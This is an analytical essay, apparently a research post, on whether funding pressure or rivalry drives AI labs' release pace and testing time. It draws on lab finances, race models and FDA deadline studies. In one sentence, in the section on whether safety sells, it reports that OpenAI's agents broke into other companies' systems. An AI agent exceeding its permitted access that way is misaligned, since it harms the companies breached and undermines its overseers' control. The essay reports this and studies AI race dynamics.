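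Longer gaps between releases might still be useful, because they would give outside researchers more time to study each model and companies more time to fix the security flaws it could exploit. Amodei argued in his essay that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. But that work requires staff and computing power, and Amodei was describing a slowdown among labs that can afford both. A lab that slows down because it has run out of money may have no one left to work on safety during the extra time.

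Rivals may also refuse to slow down. The employees' petition acknowledged that no lab could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. A downturn would avoid this problem if it hit every lab equally, since no lab would have to trust the others to slow down, but real downturns are uneven. If OpenAI had to cut training while Google could still borrow, Google would gain ground and OpenAI might feel more pressure to release whatever it had ready.

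Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, doubted that other AI companies would slow down if the leaders did. American labs and officials especially fear losing ground to China, whose freely downloadable models have been catching up. Governments could also keep a race going after private investors stop funding it. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

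### Expected and actual downturns

The disagreement over whether scarce money speeds labs up or slows them down is partly about timing. Suppose a lab believes in January that investors will withdraw in July. It has already paid for the computing to train a model that will be finished in April. Its testers want until August, but the lab has a reason to release in June, while investors are still buying. If the investors do leave in July, the lab can no longer pay for the larger model it had planned for the following year. Because it rushed one release and delayed the next, someone who counted its releases over the two years might see no change in pace.

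An expected downturn can also slow a lab. A cautious lab might save cash and order less computing power, leaving it less to train with a year or two later, even if the downturn never came. An actual downturn can make a lab hurry if it has a nearly finished model and only a few months of cash. Still, fear of a shortage should mainly affect models close to release, whereas those a lab has not yet started should be affected mainly by an actual shortage.

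The September calls came before most frontier labs had run short of money. OpenAI had some reason to worry and Anthropic had less, while the firms whose borrowing costs rose sharply that autumn were the weaker computing firms. The calls are therefore good evidence that lab leaders could favour a slower pace while they still had plenty to spend, but we can infer little from them about what those leaders would do if money ran short.

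## The view that rivals, not investors, set the release schedule

Both views so far assume that lab leaders consider investors when they choose a release date. In one of the few public explanations of such a choice, Altman cited a competitor. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at mathematics and coding. Altman wrote on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The lack of similar remarks about funding proves little, because a chief executive can talk cheerfully about competition, but saying that a model is early because money might run out would frighten the investors the company needs.

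### Launches that answered other launches

Late in 2025 OpenAI seemed to respond to a rival again. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and in early December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing.

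Google is a better test case than OpenAI, which has spent most of its recent history raising money or preparing to. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it worried that the chatbot's mistakes would hurt its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. A rival's launch was enough to change Google's mind, even though its parent company, Alphabet, made about $60 billion in profit in 2022 and didn't need Bard to pay its bills.

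Investors still had some influence, since even a company that never has to raise money can care a great deal about its share price. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

### Do labs with more money take more time?

If fear of losing funding had much effect on releases, the labs with the most secure funding should release more slowly or test for longer. Alphabet backs Google DeepMind. Anthropic also had ample cash. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more at the end of June. OpenAI was the most exposed of the three to a funding downturn. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public, OpenAI lost $20.92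 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. It was still trying to fill a funding round in late 2026.

Google doesn't look patient, though on this reasoning it should be the most patient lab. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety tests. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable by the time it filed for its listing, so its schedule doesn't seem slow either.

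This is weak evidence. Nobody seems to have published a like-for-like comparison of testing time at the three labs, and each lab decides which version of a model counts as near-final. Google has its own reason to hurry, since chatbots threaten its search business. A lab exposed to a funding downturn might also test more carefully than a rich one, to avoid a scandal before a share sale.

Anthropic's unwillingness to slow down unilaterally is stronger evidence for this view. The company has $131 billion, enough to pay for many more weeks of testing. In Mowshowitz's reading of its registration statement, it won't slow down because its competitors would keep going.

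### Anthropic's cash and its bills

Anthropic could still worry about money because its cash is small compared with its spending commitments. The $131 billion comes from the October filing, whose accounts ran to the end of June, and the commitments have grown since then. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion in October. The company's amended filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, and EconoTimes reports when the payments fall due.

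| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Cash on hand, mid-2026 | about $131 billion |
| Commitments due in the year from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Commitments before the end of 2030, including that year | $451.6 billion |
| All commitments, to 2045 | $900.9 billion |

Without any revenue from customers, Anthropic's cash would cover the first year's commitments almost twice over but would run out before 2030. If quarterly revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion over those four and a quarter years. Adding the cash gives $419 billion, which is $32 billion less than the commitments for the period, and payroll would add to that shortfall.

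Growth would close that gap, and revenue was still rising by almost half in a quarter. But little of this revenue is guaranteed. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in future revenue under contract. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash it needs for these commitments.

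The $895.4 billion total may also overstate or understate what Anthropic has promised. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of it either depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside the total. Depending on which of these count, Anthropic has promised between about $680 billion and more than $1 trillion. At least $276.2 billion goes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, though Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) points out that Anthropic pays only as they deliver.

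A lab with plenty of cash can still worry that investors will become less willing to fund it. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. If those forecasts are right, there is still about a one in ten chance that demand will fall short of the plan, and Anthropic would then want to be able to raise money.

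A loss of funding would take effect slowly, however. If investors withdrew in early 2027, Anthropic could keep paying for its computing for a year or more, and releasing one model two weeks early would barely change its position. Cash also didn't seem to be the company's main concern in the third quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Largely because of that spending, an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. A lab anxious to save cash would probably have rationed its customers' usage instead. Amodei says the danger of buying too little capacity is that customers go to competitors.

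### Models that are ready sooner

Labs might also release models more often because they finish them sooner. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. It estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

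The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivalry evidently affects what labs publish, whether or not it affects when they release models.

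METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI helping with research, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

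Doubling the overall pace takes a much larger speed-up in research work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on training computing and on better methods for using it. If computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that

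rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experimental computing).

If computing for experiments stays the same, the labour needed to improve methods rises with the square of the speed, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimated that it takes roughly ten times as much, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra doubted that the company could have matched this by hiring any number of people, which suggests that a shortage of money for staff would now slow research less than it once did, although a shortage of computing would still slow it.

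Faster research puts pressure on labs to shorten testing, even when nobody is worried about funding. Suppose a lab used to release a model every 26 weeks and tested each for four. If it now makes the same progress in 13 weeks, the same testing takes up nearly a third of the interval instead of about 15 per cent. And when rivals improve twice as fast, a four-week delay sets a lab back as far as an eight-week delay once did. Automated tests can speed up along with the research, but trials with human participants can't speed up nearly as much.

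METR's finding is a serious but unproven alternative explanation for short release intervals in 2026. METR measured models' abilities, not their release dates, and a lab could keep its old schedule and make each new model a bigger improvement. The acceleration METR found also began around October 2025, so it can't explain anything labs did before then.

Anthropic agrees about the direction. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. On 2 November the company said it might "imminently meet" that threshold, and on 10 November it said it had, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's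 early-warning threshold. A lab whose research is speeding up can thus be late in recognising what its models can do, even if it is well funded.

### Whether safety sells

Competition for customers could also encourage labs to test carefully. Businesses paying by usage supplied about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its systems has good reason to want a reliable one. A lab could lose sales almost immediately after a serious failure, because many of these customers can leave at short notice.

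Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that misbehaving models are "a real investment risk" that grows as agents get more autonomy. He said the results could include legal liability, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to customers' trust. He wanted investors to look for information about testing and monitoring in Anthropic's S-1. If enough of them did, a lab preparing to sell shares would have a financial reason to test more.

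But Rolfes also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. The same shareholder can want both more testing and an earlier launch. Customers, meanwhile, care mainly about risks to themselves. A bank cares whether an agent will corrupt its records, but it has much less reason to pay for months of work on whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, since the harm would fall mostly on other people. In a competitive market, labs might therefore keep up reliability testing while cutting back on tests for catastrophic risks.

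The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of whether buyers put safety first. If they did, OpenAI should have lost ground to Anthropic after disclosing in July that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had gained ground instead. He blamed Anthropic's slower growth partly on data-retention problems with Fable and on customers' dislike of several Opus models, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. A good model seems to have outweighed a very public safety failure, though one quarter can't settle the matter, and the complaint about data retention suggests that customers do care about some kinds of trust.

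### Why rivalry and funding are hard to separate

Someone who blames investors for hasty releases can accept nearly all of this and reply that labs fear their rivals partly because falling behind hurts their funding. For example, Rolfes thought weak sales in early 2026 had delayed OpenAI's listing. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes the reverse effect, a flywheel in which more revenue pays for more computing, which helps a lab build the next model.

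Pressure from rivals and pressure from investors are linked, but they may not be equally strong at every lab. Suppose a rival launches a better model, and four more weeks of testing would cost a lab $500 million in lost sales. That is less than half a per cent of Anthropic's cash. A lab halfway through a difficult funding round might have to show investors the drop in sales before they had signed, so it would have much more reason than Anthropic to cut the testing short. Anyone who compared release dates only with rivals' launches would wrongly attribute that extra haste to competition instead of the funding round.

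## What economic models predict for firms racing under a deadline

Economists study pressures like these by writing down what a firm wants and working out how its best choice changes as they vary one factor at a time. The answers depend heavily on the assumptions, but readers can see what they are. A small example with invented numbers shows how the deadline, prize and budget effects could each change the time a lab spends on testing.

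### How long should a lab test?

Suppose a lab has a finished model and must release it before investors will put in more money. It chooses the number of weeks, T, to spend on testing. Its expected payoff is

F·exp(−λT) − cT − pL·exp(−kT)

where exp(−x) means e⁻ˣ, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as x grows. F is the value of the funding round, and λ is the hazard rate of the funding window closing, so F·exp(−λT) is what the lab can expect to raise if it waits T weeks. Each week of delay costs c, mostly in lost sales. An untested model has a probability p of causing an accident that costs the lab L, and testing lowers that probability at a rate k.

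The lab should keep testing until another week costs as much as it saves. Differentiating the payoff with respect to T and setting the result to zero gives

kpL·exp(−kT) = c + λF·exp(−λT).

The left side is the expected accident loss that another week of testing avoids. The right side is the cost of the delay plus the funding the lab can expect to lose because the window might close that week.

Suppose the funding round is worth $10 billion, each week of delay costs $0.5 billion, and an accident would cost the lab $100 billion. An untested model has a 20 per cent chance of an accident, and k is 0.25 a week. If funding is secure (λ = 0), the lab tests for 4 × ln 10, or 9.2, weeks, which leaves a 2.0 per cent risk of an accident. If the funding window closes at a rate of 5 per cent a week (λ = 0.05), the lab tests for 7.1 weeks, which leaves a 3.4 per cent risk. The deadline therefore shortens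 testing by about two weeks.

A rate of 5 per cent a week is very high, since it means the window has almost a one in five chance of closing each month. At 5 per cent a month, the lab would lose less than a week of testing.

| Change to the example | Weeks of testing | Accident risk left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding is secure | 9.2 | 2.0% |
| Window closes at 5% a month | 8.4 | 2.4% |
| Window closes at 5% a week | 7.1 | 3.4% |
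| 5% a week, and the round is worth half as much | 8.1 | 2.7% |
| 5% a week, and an accident also forfeits the round | 7.4 | 3.1% |
| 5% a week, and the round and the accident loss both halve | 5.1 | 5.5% |
| 5% a week, and testing works a fifth more slowly | 7.8 | 4.2% |

Halving the value of the round adds a week of testing, because the lab has less to lose if the window closes. This is the prize effect most people expect. But a downturn also lowers the lab's future value, which is much of what it would lose in an accident. If the round and the accident loss both halve, the lab tests for only 5.1 weeks, because a company with little left to lose has less reason to be careful. Field studies of other industries are a better guide than algebra to whether firms behave that way. If the cost of delay also halves, every term in the equation shrinks equally and the lab goes back to 7.1 weeks.

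The last row shows the effect of a smaller budget. A lab that lays off some of its testers learns less each week, so it tests for slightly longer but still releases a more dangerous model. Anyone who looked only at testing time would think the lab's safety had improved.

A known closing date can do much more damage than an uncertain one modelled as a hazard rate, or none at all, depending on when it falls. If investors will certainly leave at the end of week 12, the lab tests for its preferred 9.2 weeks and the date has no effect. If they will leave at the end of week three, the lab releases after three weeks, with a 9.4 per cent risk of an accident, because missing the round would cost $10 billion while more testing would avoid only about $7.4 billion in expected accident losses.

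### Which assumptions matter most

The formula counts only the lab's own loss from an accident. Suppose the total loss to everyone, including the lab, is ten times as large. With secure funding, the best testing time for society would then be 18.4 weeks, twice what the lab chooses. That gap is much larger than the two weeks lost to the closing window, so even a lab with no funding worries would test far too little.

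The results also depend heavily on k, the assumed rate at which testing lowers risk, and a deadline has the most effect when that rate is low. If k is 0.1 a week instead of 0.25, the lab tests for 13.9 weeks when funding is secure, which leaves a risk of 5.0 per cent. When the funding window closes at a rate of 5 per cent a week, the lab tests for only 8.9 weeks and the remaining risk is 8.2 per cent.

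Assuming a constant detection rate probably overstates how well testing works. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that detect some levels of danger better than others. In the model, testing gives a lower bound on how dangerous a system is, and evaluators can miss a severe danger because they have few tests sensitive to it. Spending more weeks testing for well-understood dangers wouldn't do much to reveal it.

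The example also assumes that there is only one lab and that it has to release its model before it can raise money. Race models include more than one lab, and finance models allow a lab to raise money before release.

### What the winner gains over the losers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work on AI races starts from. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser. The paper calls e "enmity", but it can also stand for the profit a company misses by coming second.

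Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain equals the loss when

s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

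Knowing more about other teams can increase the risk of disaster. When every team can see everyone's capability, the leader only needs enough safety to make catching up unattractive to the team behind, which equals its lead divided by e. In the two-team example, the average risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent because the leader often has a close rival.

The model doesn't include time or investors, so it can't predict how a deadline affects firms, but it can predict how changes to the prize do. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used it to study a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits. They found that safety doesn't change when every firm's payoff is multiplied by the same number, but increases when the gap between the winner's and losers' payoffs narrows.

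For example, suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.25 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.25. If the firms then pledge half of any windfall to causes that they regard as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the effective value of e falls to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the leader's safety level rises to 0.4. The leader still wins but has less reason to take risks to do so.

This implies that a funding downturn that lowers the value of all AI companies wouldn't necessarily make labs more careful. If every lab expects a third less profit whether it wins or loses, each makes the same choice as before. Labs would take more care if investors stopped paying a large premium for the leader, and less if investors abandoned every lab except the leader, which is roughly what happens when only a few companies can go public.

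### Impatience and the choice to slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, but real labs can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can do this and ask when they would slow down without a government making them.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's capability stays within the level that safety knowledge covers. Beyond that level, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's.

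The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a number that measures how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting slowdown |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, while all-out racing breaks down |

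In one example, the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Both firms would be better off going slowly. But if the leader waits for its rival to catch up and the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

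Impatience pushes the firms towards racing. The model represents it with a discount rate, the rate at which a firm marks down future money. A race earns money early and becomes most dangerous late, so a firm that cares less about the future also cares less about the danger. The example uses a discount rate of 3 per unit of the model's time. Raising it to 6 lowers the effective hazard to about 0.53, and at 6.5 the hazard falls just below 0.5, too low for the firms to sustain a slowdown. The discount rate makes no difference if the risk is the same however far the leader has gone beyond safety.

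*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, is a useful check on how general this is. In its model, each of the two firms can only advance at full speed or stop permanently. The danger comes from building more advanced technology, not from using it, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

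If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the percentage gain in profit from a little more progress equals the added chance of losing everything. The discount rate does not affect this limit, because the gain and the possible loss apply to the same future profits, and heavier discounting shrinks both in proportion. The size of those profits does not affect the limit either, for the same reason.

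Rivalry raises the limit on how far firms advance. With the numbers from one of the paper's examples, firms would stop after about 1.0 units of progress if they split the market evenly whatever they did, but could continue to as much as 3.5 if the more advanced firm took a larger share.

Impatience matters again when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The first to stop loses ground until the other follows, and an impatient firm won't wait long for the benefits of stopping. In another example in *Racing to Ruin*, the firms can keep each other racing forever if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. Doubling the discount rate lowers that threshold to 7.5.

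Impatience makes a race worse in two situations, when the danger comes late and when a firm that holds back has to wait for its rival to do the same. AI labs are probably in both, since risks should grow with capabilities and labs can hide unreleased models.

### A closing window as a form of impatience

None of these models includes a funding window, but under some conditions a closing window should have the same effect as a higher discount rate. This is an inference from the mathematics, and neither of the papers by Fudenberg and Koh tests it.

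A firm with discount rate r multiplies money it will receive at time t by exp(−rt). Suppose the funding window closes at a constant hazard rate λ, and the firm earns nothing after it closes. The probability that the firm is still in business at time t is then exp(−λt). Multiplying the two factors gives exp(−(r + λ)t), so the firm should act as if its discount rate were r + λ.

Those conditions are strict, because the hazard must not depend on what the lab does and a closure must ruin the lab. A lab as rich as Anthropic would survive a closure, so only a small part of λ belongs in its discount rate. A lab that gets its money by releasing a model also escapes the hazard once it has the money. In the worked example, the hazard applies only to the funding round, and the lab still fears an accident as much as before. Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh give the two firms the same discount rate, so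 they are a poor guide to a race between a rich lab and one that is running out of cash.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a way to estimate how much an added hazard could matter. The model covers a takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety before the most dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

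A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of becoming the market leader, and π is the prize for leading, as a share of the industry's final value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize share of one half, Gan gets a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 comes from competition for the prize. If the labs agreed on a common rule, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent.

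In this scenario, racing labs spend half their computing on capability research and get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing on research. Competition was therefore bound to look important, since something had to explain why the labs moved so fast despite the danger.

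If a funding window has a 5 per cent chance of closing each month, and one closure in ten ruins a lab, then by the reasoning above the discount rate rises by half a percentage point, to 0.75 per cent a month. The racing hurdle becomes 9.8 per cent. Going by Gan's other results, the labs would put more than three-quarters of their computing into capability research, but the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 75 to about 80 per cent, because they were already racing almost as fast as they could. Under a common rule, the chance would double from 6 to 12 per cent.

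If every closure ruined a lab, the discount rate would be 5.25 per cent a month. Racing labs would reach the model's speed limit, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 per cent. With a common rule, the chance would now be a little over 50 per cent, because labs that expected to go bankrupt soon would agree to much less delay. This calculation ignores that a bankrupt lab would also stop adding to the danger. Still, it suggests that fear of losing funding might weaken an agreement to slow down more than it would speed up an existing race.

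The prize effect is large in this model. With κ fixed, halving the prize's share of the industry's value cuts research from 50 to 8.4 per cent of computing, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. But a downturn would have this effect only if it reduced the leader's premium proportionally more than the value of the other labs. If both fell by half, neither the prize's share nor the labs' choices would change. Bova, Müller and Harack's result follows the same logic.

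Gan also varied the share of computing that every lab devotes to safety research, which gives a rough idea of the budget effect. Cutting that share from 10 to 5 per cent raises the chance of catastrophe from 67.5 to 75 per cent. The increase would be larger if the labs didn't respond to the greater danger by slowing their capability research. The labs in the model can't choose their own safety share, so the model can't predict whether a shortage of money would lead them to cut it.

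A squeeze on one lab would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than a squeeze on all of them. When one of the three labs in Gan's model nearly stopped its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing. The chance of catastrophe fell to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as when every lab was bound to the same limit.

### Raising the money early

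The lab in the worked example rushes because it can't raise money until it releases its model. If it could raise the $10 billion beforehand, the closing window would no longer affect its decision, and it would test for 9.2 weeks again.

Firms that expect funding to become scarce have good reason to raise it early. Bolton, Chen and Wang (2013), in *Market Timing, Investment, and Risk Management*, modelled a company that is unsure how easily it can raise money in future. The company sells shares in good times even if it has no immediate use for the cash, and it cuts investment and pays less to its shareholders in bad times. They found that these preparations could substantially smooth out the effect of financial shocks on the company's real activity.

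A lab can weaken the deadline effect by raising money early. A sensible lab would sell shares while investors were keen, then let its testers take as long as they needed, and a later loss of funding would affect it less. But a lab that has waited too long can't do this, and neither can one whose investors will fund it only after seeing its next model.

In an earlier working-paper version, the same economists found that firms may invest less when they expect funding to get cheaper, presumably because they benefit from waiting. By the same reasoning, a lab that expects funding to get more expensive would have a reason to invest more, and sooner. A 2012 draft adds that when good conditions won't last, a company short of cash can be led to gamble because it wants to sell shares before they end. Releasing a barely tested AI model in the hope of a successful funding round would be a similar gamble,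 though the economic model is about investment and doesn't include product safety.

Investors may also change which companies they fund. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models investors who fear that nobody will fund a start-up's next stage. They can protect the company by giving it more money at the outset, but they then lose some of the benefit of stopping if early results are bad.

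Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $1 billion to test an idea and another $9 billion to build it, and that it has a 20 per cent chance of working. Investors who pay in stages spend $2.8 billion on average. If they have to commit the whole $10 billion at the start and can't get any of it back, they spend more than three times as much. Financing risk therefore hurts the most experimental companies most, and investors move towards safer ones.

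A frontier lab that expected a funding downturn might try to look like a safer investment, either by rushing out a product that earns money or by dropping an expensive training run and selling more of its existing products.

### An experiment with people in a race

All these models assume that firms work out their best choice and make it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited volunteers online, paired them up, and asked each to run a company in a race to develop a technology.

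In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in the short term. Against a player who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1, while against a player who chose Unsafe, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

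A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The researchers' two main preregistered predictions both failed. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, though the researchers had expected them to choose it less often at 90. The standardised difference between the groups was negligible, at −0.03. Contrary to the second prediction, players who took more risks in a separate gambling task did not choose Unsafe more often in the race.

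The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent later. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which was more often than the other groups, though the differences were small to moderate (effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32). One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the table of averages clearly supports this one. People did respond to danger, but many kept taking risks even when a player who always chose Unsafe and won would lose everything nine times out of ten.

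The opponent's previous choice had a stronger effect. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the last round, a player's odds of choosing it were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, which would raise an even chance to about 65 to 70 per cent. This fits the view that labs respond mainly to their rivals, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against reading it as cause and effect.

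The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind may lead people to take risks, but this experiment doesn't establish it. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when players' first-round choices were left out of the calculation. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk-taking. In the simpler models too, players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

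The experiment also differs from an AI race in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In a real race other people could bear most of the harm, which ought to make Unsafe more tempting. The players also didn't have to raise money. Each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which is rather like the hazard rate of a closing funding window, but that chance was the same for every group, so we can't tell from the results whether people take more risks when the end is likely to come sooner. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by running the same game with a 10 per cent chance for some pairs and 40 per cent for others.

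## How financial pressure affected safety in other industries

Companies in other industries have payrolls to meet, so they offer better evidence than an online game with a £2 prize. Airlines, factories and drug regulators have recorded accidents and other harms for decades, and researchers have compared those records with firms' finances and deadlines. Most of the results support the worry that pressure makes products and workplaces less safe, but the effects vary a lot in size, and some studies suggest the opposite.

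### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The closest evidence on deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the agency's reviewers, and in return the agency has to work faster. It has six months to review a priority drug, one that promises a significant improvement on existing treatments, and ten months (12 before 1997) to review any other drug. If the FDA reviews fewer than 90% of drugs on time, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars that pay its staff. This risk to its funding makes the deadlines unusually relevant to AI labs.

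The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011). Under the six-month limit, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before the law, approvals did not cluster in month six.

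Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that about 14 per cent of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

FDA officials disputed the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had also missed many. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, the rate was 15 per cent among the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines and 5 per cent among the 226 others.

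Those percentages represent about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others. With numbers this small, four or five missing warnings are enough to raise the comparison group's rate from 3 to 5 per cent. The finding held after the correction, but it depends on about two dozen drugs.

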